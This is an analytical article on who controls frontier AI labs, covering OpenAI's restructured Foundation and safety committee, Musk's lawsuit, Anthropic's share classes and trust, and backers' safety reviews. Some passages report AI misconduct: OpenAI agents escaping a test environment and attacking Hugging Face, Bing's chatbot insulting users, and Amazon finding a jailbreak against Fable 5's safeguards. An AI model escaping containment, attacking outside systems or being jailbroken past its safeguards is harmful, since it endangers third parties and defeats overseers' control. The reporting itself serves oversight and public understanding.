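| Who chooses the company's leaders | The nonprofit's board | Shareholders, as in most companies | The Foundation appoints all directors |
| Limit on investors' returns | A multiple of the money invested | None | None |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | All profit above the caps | Ordinary shares | About 26% of the shares, plus the warrant |
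| What directors must weigh on safety | The mission, ahead of profit | The mission alongside shareholders' returns | Only the mission |

The Foundation appoints directors through special Class N shares, so this power does not depend on how much of the company it owns. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between OpenAI and the California Attorney General describes the arrangement. The Foundation must approve any change to the company's stated mission, any sale of the company and most new shares that would carry a vote on directors. Selling ordinary shares to new investors therefore dilutes the Foundation's economic stake without reducing its control.

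The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but does not describe its power to remove them that way, which leaves open whether others might share the removal power. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but not a veto.

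### What the attorneys general obtained on safety

The two attorneys general obtained an exception for OpenAI to the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. On "safety and security issues", its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the directors would need to amend it to escape the rule.

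The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can require extra precautions or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety-related actions. The committee already had some of these powers under a September 2024 resolution, so the attorneys general partly protected an existing arrangement.

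The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the directors' papers and any other safety information they get. Like Microsoft's observer in 2023, he has no vote on the company's board, but his committee can stop a release.

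Other terms let the states keep watching:

- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Its senior managers must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- California's attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major transactions.
- At least one Foundation director besides Kolter must stay off the company's board from October 2026.

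None of the investors' known funding conditions goes this far on safety. The attorneys general had invested nothing, but they could insist on safety conditions because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object. However, they depend heavily on OpenAI for facts. Bonta's office states in the memorandum that it relied on what OpenAI told it, and it agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out nothing material.

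### What happened in the first year

Not For Private Gain, written by people from the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, checked the promises one by one in September 2026. It calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, but it concluded that OpenAI had complied with several terms and reported evidence in OpenAI's favour. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models. The committee had also caused other delays by asking for more data, and he said he had met no resistance.

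The report raises doubts about how closely the committee can follow OpenAI's work. Its members are part-time directors, and the report found no public evidence of staff who help them oversee the company. Apart from Kolter, every Foundation director also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. By early September OpenAI had neither named the second Foundation-only director nor published its first annual report, although neither was due until the autumn.

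A security failure in July 2026 was a harder test of the arrangement. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible. OpenAI had resumed similar testing on 7 July, three days after agents crashed one of its internal servers. Not For Private Gain asks whether managers who considered only the mission would have resumed testing so quickly. OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation, but it has not said whether managers had told the committee about the earlier failures, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee misjudged the danger or didn't know about it.

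The public also does not know which decisions count as "safety and security issues". Releasing a model presumably counts, but signing a computing contract so large that any pause becomes very expensive might not, even though it could affect safety more than many individual releases. If the company's directors interpret the phrase narrowly, they can weigh shareholders' profits in most of their decisions.

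### Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft

Musk asked the courts to reverse the change altogether. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to use the money for the public purpose he gave it for. He said Altman and Brockman breached the trust by moving staff and intellectual property into the for-profit company and enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its investments.

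According to NPR's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI to dismantle its for-profit company. OpenAI replied that his donations came with no conditions, that he had supported a for-profit arm himself, and that he was attacking a competitor of his own lab, xAI.

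Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, because the central claim depended on whether a charitable trust existed, which she considered "a toss-up". She also thought the public interest in the question justified an early trial on it.

In January 2026 the judge threw out Musk's claims that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself and interfered with his contract, but she kept the claim that it had aided a breach, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). That claim required Musk to show that Microsoft knew about the wrongdoing. She found "considerable evidence" that it had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion", enough for a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI,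 Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Her finding meant only that a jury could reasonably agree with Musk. Microsoft maintained that it had known of no conditions on his donations. At the start of the trial, its lawyer told jurors that they would hear little from the company because it faced a single claim, The American Lawyer (2026) reported.

The jury never decided whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its purpose. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The question about Microsoft depended on the claim against OpenAI, so jurors did not need to answer it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The limit for the trust claim was three years. Musk argued that the breach became complete, or at least visible to him, only with Microsoft's 2023 investment. OpenAI pointed out that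 his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding two days later.

The lawsuit continues over other claims by Musk and xAI, who allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition through exclusive licensing and computing arrangements and by limiting the ability of OpenAI's investors to back rivals. If the claim about investors is right, OpenAI set conditions for its investors as well as accepting theirs. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that the judge doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments and appointed a mediator in July. Musk has said he will appeal the May result. He asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal immediately, but by late summer the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed an appeal.

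### Did the nonprofit end up weaker?

Critics have a good case that investors removed a safeguard. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's directors had to put the mission ahead of profit in everything OpenAI did, and the public stood to receive most of the gains if profits became extraordinarily large. The new company's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overstated this, because the board tried to do so in 2023 when it dismissed Altman, but that failed attempt is better evidence that the old safeguard was weaker than it looked.

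Whether the Foundation is better funded depends on how much OpenAI earns. Suppose the old caps had let investors and employees take a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI distributed $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received little or nothing under the old rules, but its 26% stake would bring in $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI distributed $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules and would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones, before counting the warrant or any dilution. The Foundation is better off if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse off if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

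The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Owning so much of OpenAI gives it a reason to be lenient on safety. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to spend that year. Directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. This rule is meant to keep such losses from influencing them, though they can still know about the losses.

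On paper, the nonprofit lost power over OpenAI's business and kept most of its power over safety. In practice, its remaining power may be somewhat more secure than in 2023, when no outside body was committed to defending the board's authority if it defied investors. Two attorneys general can now cite written commitments, and California can enforce its agreement in a San Francisco court. The committee's two formal requests for delay are modest evidence that its power is real. Because the dates and reasons are not public, the requests do not show whether the committee would stop a release that investors were counting on.

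## How much say do Amazon and Google have in Anthropic?

OpenAI's investors won a restructuring partly because the company needed their money by a deadline. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI in 2020, wanted to take money from large companies without giving them votes. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon and Google together owned about 28% of it, but neither could vote on its directors or other general matters. However, both also rented computers to Anthropic and sold its models, and Amazon was still one of its lenders.

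### Why Anthropic kept votes from its backers

In November 2023, while Microsoft was helping Sam Altman return to OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

Anthropic differed legally from OpenAI because it was already a public benefit corporation and its directors could not disregard shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also had less power than it has now, and chose only one of five directors. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said the aim was stability, but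 she still thought a dismissal like Altman's could happen at Anthropic.

Later developments support her view more than Israel's. The trust now elects four of the seven directors, and a board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive. The trustees could not remove Dario Amodei themselves, but they could replace their directors with people willing to vote him out.

Amazon and Google's lack of votes also does not stop them from offering jobs to Anthropic's staff, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's staff in 2023. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company has a licence to Anthropic's technology like the one that made Microsoft's offer so strong.

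### Five classes of share

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes so that it could sell a claim on its profits separately from a say in its decisions.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
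| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters | None |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including electing the directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' single share, and that the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Each has pledged to give away 80%.

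A majority of the founders decides how to cast the 50.1%. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven are therefore enough. If they cannot form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With exactly three left, two could presumably direct it.

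The founders also own Class A shares, which count towards the other 49.9%. Financial Express lists their holdings, totaling about 1.7 billion shares, including some options. If all of these could vote, the founders would have roughly 60% of the general vote.

Amazon owned 1.94 billion shares of Anthropic, more than all seven founders combined, but had no general vote. Its case is extreme, but other shareholders also hold stock without a general vote, known as Class N. Amazon held 14.7% of all the stock and 33.9% of Class N, according to figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, which means that about 43% of Anthropic's stock carries no general vote.

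Ordinary shares would not have given Amazon much say either. If every Class N share had a vote and the founders kept their votes, Amazon would have about 7% of the general vote and Google slightly less.

### What Amazon and Google own

Anthropic first put the two stakes at 14.7% and 13.7%, then revised them slightly in its final prospectus after setting the share price. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the final figures and the value of each stake at the listing price of $83 a share.

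| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested before the listing | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Bought in the private sale at the listing | Nothing | About $10 billion |
| Shares after the listing | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Share of the company | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |

Amazon lent Anthropic money through convertible notes in 2023 and 2024 and has so far turned only some of them into shares. Converting the rest would give it about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company (23.8% on the earlier figures). According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At $83, a share was worth about 40 times the lower price and 16 times the higher one.

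Amazon did not convert all its notes because it can convert them only while its stake stays at or below 12%, and it chose not to waive that cap for the listing. Its reported stake is already above 12%, so the cap is probably based on a total that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those owed to staff. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares, and Amazon's 1.94 billion are about 11% of that.

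Amazon can waive the limit, so it gives Anthropic little protection. The limit may still suit Amazon, because a stake of nearly a quarter would look less passive to competition regulators, and the notes already rise in value with the shares. Converting the rest would not obviously give Amazon any influence, since the notes it has already converted became non-voting stock.

Regulators are probably one reason the partners accepted non-voting shares. In the United States, buyers generally have to notify the competition authorities of a large purchase of voting shares, but not of non-voting shares. Britain's competition regulator had also found that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic. But Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study of these partnerships when she chaired the agency, told Axios during the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried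 regulators.

The final prospectus lists seven buyers in the $26 billion private sale of Class N shares: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC. An earlier press report gave the number as eight.

The suppliers got no votes with these shares, and some of them lost a little leverage by buying them. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips reached certain milestones, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author but links its figures to the prospectus. AMD instead paid $2.5 billion at the listing, which counts towards that promise, just as Google's $10 billion counts towards its own. Anthropic therefore got $12.5 billion without waiting for the conditions attached to it to be met.

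### What a backer can learn or demand without a vote

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once. It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces, where the partners can see its prices. Anthropic also warns that the partners may learn things about its operations that help their own competing products. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same business customers, and Amazon sells its Nova models.

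Amazon could not learn from sales figures whether a new model had behaved dangerously in testing, and Anthropic has disclosed no term that entitles Amazon or Google to safety results.

Anthropic also told investors that the cloud companies might put other customers' computing needs ahead of its own, "including competitors in which they have invested". The risk is concrete for Amazon, which has invested in OpenAI.

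Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts also set out what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent. He adds that having rights under these contracts does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Venture investors once had more formal power than Amazon or Google. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post written shortly before the listing, reconstructed the rules from the company's certificate of incorporation. Holders of voting preferred shares, which investors receive in private funding rounds, elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. If the company issued certain kinds of new stock without her approval, provisions protecting existing investors from dilution took effect.

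An earlier version of the certificate went further by requiring approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board (five directors on a board of seven) for some decisions, which were listed in an agreement that Anthropic did not publish. This gave investors a weak form of control, because enough of the other directors could approve a decision without her.

The preferred shareholders no longer have their own board seat. Since the listing, the general vote has elected three directors, and the founders control that vote. The founders can still choose a venture investor for the board, but they don't have to.

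The trust has a right to information that looks more relevant to safety. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of the company's shares changes hands, which presumably gives the trustees time to act through their directors. This could matter a great deal if a cloud partner wanted to take over a powerful model, and the notice goes to the trustees rather than to the partner's fellow investors.

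### How the trust uses its majority

The trust has five trustee seats, four of which were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

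Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Amazon and Google have no part in this. Before making an appointment, the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes the president, Daniela Amodei. The committee can object but cannot veto the appointment.

A stock exchange usually expects such a committee to consist of independent directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Its audit and pay committees are fully independent.

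The trust had a one-seat majority on the board and lost it in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned. It had not replaced him by early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for at least four months he could have had the deciding vote. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, so the delay is hard to understand.

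One of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement, according to a chart in Zinner's article. If whoever gives the approval can withhold it indefinitely, the trust could be sure of filling only three of the seven seats.

Even with a full board majority, the trust would have to act through the directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can elect and remove them but has no direct power over the chief executive or the release of a model. Directors also owe duties to the company and its shareholders, whoever chose them. They could reject the trustees' view of a particular model, and the trust's remedy would be to replace them.

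### Who can overrule the trust?

Even if Amazon and Google cannot elect directors, they might still have influence if shareholders could abolish the body that elects most of the board. Whether shareholders can do that depends on several documents, one of which Anthropic rewrote for the listing.

Under the certificate in force in early October, shareholders needed the trust's consent and large majorities in several classes of stock to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one. loops found nothing in that document that let shareholders override the trust, but suspected that the trust agreement contained such a provision. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, to which the trust seemed to be a party and which could conceivably have determined whom it appointed.

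Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, examined the public filing three weeks later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The filing had introduced the founders' controlling share and the Class E shares that give employees a vote on limited matters, so he and loops were looking at different arrangements.

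The strongest criticism of Anthropic's structure is that the people who run the company can remove the trust's check on them if their staff agree. Employees would probably be less neutral than they sound, because many hold Anthropic stock, which would lose value if the trust halted an important model. They could vote, so they would not need to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

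The rule still keeps the decision away from Amazon and Google. Neither company could vote the trust out. To get rid of it, either would have to persuade the founders and enough of the employees, perhaps by offering better computing terms in return. Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore more relevant to whether anyone can restrain the founders than to whether the cloud companies control Anthropic.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the company's founders have left. The founders' special share will then lapse, and the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Because only one group comes up for election at a time, a hostile buyer would need several years to replace the board. This would slow down a cloud company that wanted to take over Anthropic, but also shareholders with a legitimate complaint.

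The filing also covers the possible loss of the trust's own share. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public purpose. Anthropic said the provisions were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

### Is the trust a safety body?

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The four trustees' careers support this view. They have run organisations, advised on national security, managed a financial crisis and done physics, and none is mainly known for AI safety work. Paul Christiano, who founded an AI safety research group, was a trustee in 2023.

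Anthropic says the trust should include expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The present trustees only partly meet that standard, although a fifth seat is open.

Trustees may not need to evaluate a model themselves. Their main job is to choose directors, and Bernanke may be better at that than a machine-learning researcher. But they do need to know when a director is wrong about safety. If none of them can tell, they have to rely on the company's own staff. The same dependence left OpenAI's old board struggling to find out what was going on.

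At the time of the filing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both (loops infers this for Liddell, because the other seats were accounted for). Narasimhan has useful long experience in a regulated industry where a dangerous product can kill people, but neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher.

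Well before the listing, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called the trust and board weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. It argues that the need to raise money and keep up with rivals shapes Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. The later disclosures answer part of the complaint about secrecy and show that investors had little formal influence. They do not cover informal influence, which seems to be the post's main concern.

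Anthropic declined to comment on the structure to Reuters, so its best reply is in the prospectus, where it describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns there that the arrangement may lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, even over the long term.

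This reasonably answers anyone who fears that Amazon or Google will take control, but not Mowshowitz, who asks what happens if the founders themselves are wrong. Anthropic is in effect asking the public to trust seven people who have worked together for years and have so far agreed on most things.

### The defence department dispute

In 2026 Anthropic fought the US defence department over the company's limits on military use of its models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Such laws exist mainly to protect government systems from suppliers that could endanger them. A label meant for untrustworthy suppliers could also worry private customers, so Anthropic might have lost much more than military contracts.

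Anthropic's backers had reasons to want different things. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the defence department, so they might have preferred a quick compromise. They also earned fees from selling Claude and, as shareholders, would have lost money if other customers had abandoned it. A venture fund hoping for a listing that year would have wanted a quick end to the dispute on almost any terms.

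None of Anthropic's backers had a known right to settle the dispute. Amazon and Google had no vote, and the preferred shareholders elected only one of the directors. A backer that wanted Anthropic to give in would have had to persuade its management or threaten it through a contract. Such conversations can stay private for years. Microsoft's 2023 messages to Altman became public only because Musk sued.

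Amazon, Google and the investors in Anthropic's May funding round all put in money while its dispute with the defence department was unresolved. They may have had no opinion on military uses of AI and simply thought the shares were cheap. But the very large sums Anthropic raised made it easier for the company to keep going.

On 27 August 2026 a federal court in northern California ruled that the department's designation was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic for something the company was entitled to do. The court granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and closed the case, according to AllMind. Anthropic published its prospectus two months later.

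Anthropic took the case to judgment without a backer forcing it to settle, which is modest evidence that separating money from votes works. The evidence is only modest because the founders wanted to keep the limits, and a company seldom needs protection from investors who keep funding it. A harder test would be a dispute in which Anthropic was short of cash or computers and the backer able to supply them wanted it to give in. The case also did little to test the trust, which had no apparent reason to oppose the founders.

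The court's decision protected Anthropic from the government but not from its suppliers. If Amazon had refused to renew a computing contract because of the dispute, Anthropic could have sued only if the refusal broke the contract or the law.

### What the listing changed

Outsiders now know far more about who has a claim on Anthropic. In June, Nolan (2026) described the conversion terms of Amazon's notes as undisclosed. By November, the prospectus had made public the prices, the cap and the number of shares Amazon would receive. It also showed how much the cloud companies sell on Anthropic's behalf and how the trust fills its seats.

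Filings by Amazon and Google give journalists and regulators a starting point for monitoring the two backers. If Amazon converts more of its Anthropic notes, for example, a later filing should show it. Filings are much less likely to reveal what an Amazon executive asked Anthropic to do during a negotiation over chips.

The listing also made Anthropic less dependent on its existing backers. Zinner estimates that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the public and private sales, compared with $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September. Anthropic can therefore pay its bills for some time without more investment from Amazon or Google, though it still needs their computers.

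New shareholders got much less say than they would in an ordinary company. They cannot choose the trustees or the directors the trust elects, and the founders will outvote them on the other three directors unless the founders are divided. Founder control is not rare, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Fewer companies also have a trust that elects most of the board.

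Unlike public shareholders, Amazon mostly cannot sell its shares yet. Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* reports that agreements with the banks that managed the listing blocked Amazon's sales for the first 27 days, then released only 1.8%. The last restrictions may last until November 2027. At the start of December 2026, Amazon's stake, including the unconverted notes, was worth about $386 billion, nearly 14% of Amazon's own market value.

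A holding that large gives Amazon a strong interest in Anthropic's share price but few ways to protect it. Its Class N shares generally become voting shares only when Amazon transfers them to an unrelated buyer, so Amazon cannot cast those votes itself.

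## Have investors or cloud partners acted to make a lab safer?

A backer could make a lab more careful by delaying its computers, holding back money or hiring its staff. In the best-documented examples, backers used these powers for commercial reasons. But in a few cases, a backer has reviewed a lab's models for safety, reported a flaw in one, or bought shares in the hope that the lab would behave responsibly.

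### The safety board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Microsoft described them in a paper it wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold had to go to the board before it was first released or built into a product. Staff from both companies wrote up the harms they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The board also looked for abilities the developers had not known about. Microsoft said that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and that Microsoft then ran its own safety review of any product using them.

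On paper, this gave Microsoft more insight into safety than any contract term the FTC published. Microsoft would see test results before a release, and it had engineers who could understand them. But its description does not explain how the board made decisions, or whether one company could stop a release that the other wanted. Both companies also stood to earn money from the models under review.

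The joint board's best-known failure came in late 2022, when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. The board had not cleared the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users did not know which model they were talking to.

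Helen Toner's complaint about the missing review is as much about Sam Altman as about Microsoft. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman biographer, reported that the directors learned of the missing review from an employee, who approached one of them after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that, as he understood it, the safety board did nothing after learning of the test to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

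Microsoft has changed its account of its chatbot tests in India. Fortune (2023) noted that users there appeared to have used the chatbot, code-named Sydney, months before its public launch. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may be true of 2020, but it doesn't establish which model Indian users were talking to two years later. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft later denied that it had used GPT-4 in the Indian tests, then confirmed that it had.

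Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to hurry, because a chatbot offered its best chance in years to take search users from Google. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Techyes, OpenAI urged Microsoft to go slowly with GPT-4 in Bing and warned that reducing the model's strange answers would take time. Microsoft launched in February 2023 anyway. Within days the chatbot was insulting users, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations.

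OpenAI was more cautious than Microsoft on this occasion, although it had its own chatbot to sell and stood to benefit from a slower Bing rollout. Bing's rude replies did little damage. The skipped review matters more because it shows that Microsoft could treat the board's approval as optional when a product was urgent.

Mira Murati's testimony suggests that Altman also treated the board as optional.

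It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves release decisions for Microsoft's most advanced models to its own executives and gives a joint board no role, but it mainly covers models Microsoft makes itself. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee now oversees OpenAI's releases and can halt them. Since April 2026 OpenAI has also been free to sell through any cloud, so a board shared with Microsoft could no longer cover every way OpenAI's models reach the public.

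### What cloud companies check before they sell a lab's model

Microsoft and Amazon each publish a safety framework that sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Microsoft wrote its framework after joining 15 other AI companies in making safety commitments to governments in May 2024.

Microsoft rates its most capable models as low, medium, high or critical risk in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It promises not to release a model rated high or critical until extra safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low, and to pause both development and release if they cannot. These are strong promises, but executives who also answer for the company's profits make the final decision on each model.

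The framework covers another company's model only if Microsoft trains it further, using more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Selling OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through Azure involves no such training, so the strictest rules generally do not apply to the most capable models Microsoft sells.

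Microsoft's framework does not require it to do further review or add safeguards for Anthropic models that it only sells. Anthropic first gave one of its models, Mythos, only to selected organisations because it could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Microsoft defines a model as a high cyber risk if it gives less skilled attackers this kind of help. If Microsoft had built Mythos, it would probably have had to do further review and add safeguards before releasing it.

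Microsoft applies its general AI policies to all the models it deploys, which has some effect on other companies' models. In 2023, for example, it offered Meta's Llama 2 on its cloud with a filter against harmful content switched on by default. The filter catches dangerous answers, but Microsoft cannot use it to determine whether the model is safe to sell.

Amazon similarly wrote its danger thresholds for "an Amazon frontier model", and its report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes using them on its own Nova models. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), makes a broader promise about models it sells for others. AWS says in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that it considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" when it releases models. This is a statement of values, and nobody could use it to predict which model AWS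 would refuse.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the testing to the lab, because it knows the model best and repeating every test would cost money and delay releases. But the lab also has the most to gain from a favourable result, and a tester with a different employer might catch what the lab missed.

Cloud partners do more to monitor their customers than to oversee labs. According to AWS (2026), Anthropic classes its riskiest models as Covered Models, which come with extra safety review wherever they are sold. When Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, went on sale in June 2026, customers of Bedrock, Amazon's AI marketplace, had to let Amazon share their data with Anthropic for review. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that many of them had chosen Bedrock because their data never left Amazon's systems.

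Amazon took over safety review with the next version, Fable 5.1. AWS keeps customers' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days so that its staff can review them, and it does not have to send them to Anthropic. The staff can therefore spot a customer trying to plan an attack, and they may notice if the model helps.

In this case the change served both safety and commerce, since it also removed a reason for customers to avoid the new model. However, the lab itself required the review, imposing a safety condition on a backer it supplied.

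### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

The clearest case of a backer acting on a safety concern involves Amazon and Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic had said the model's safeguards would stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Shortly after the launch, Amazon's researchers tested the model and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model gives answers its safeguards should block. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw to the US government.

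The table combines the accounts in Herrera and Nolan's article and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) with the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy raises the flaw on a call with White House officials about another subject; they send him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two speak that day |
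| 11–12 June | At least five other companies also call senior officials |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, after 5 p.m. | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model without its approval |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic takes both models offline for everyone, because it cannot check users' nationality |
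| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Amazon's role is not entirely clear. Jassy may not have expected export controls, and he told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other labs' models. He may have been responding to a government request, since a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. Amazon would not confirm to Reuters that it had spoken to officials, and said only that governments often ask for its views on security risks (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*, 2026).

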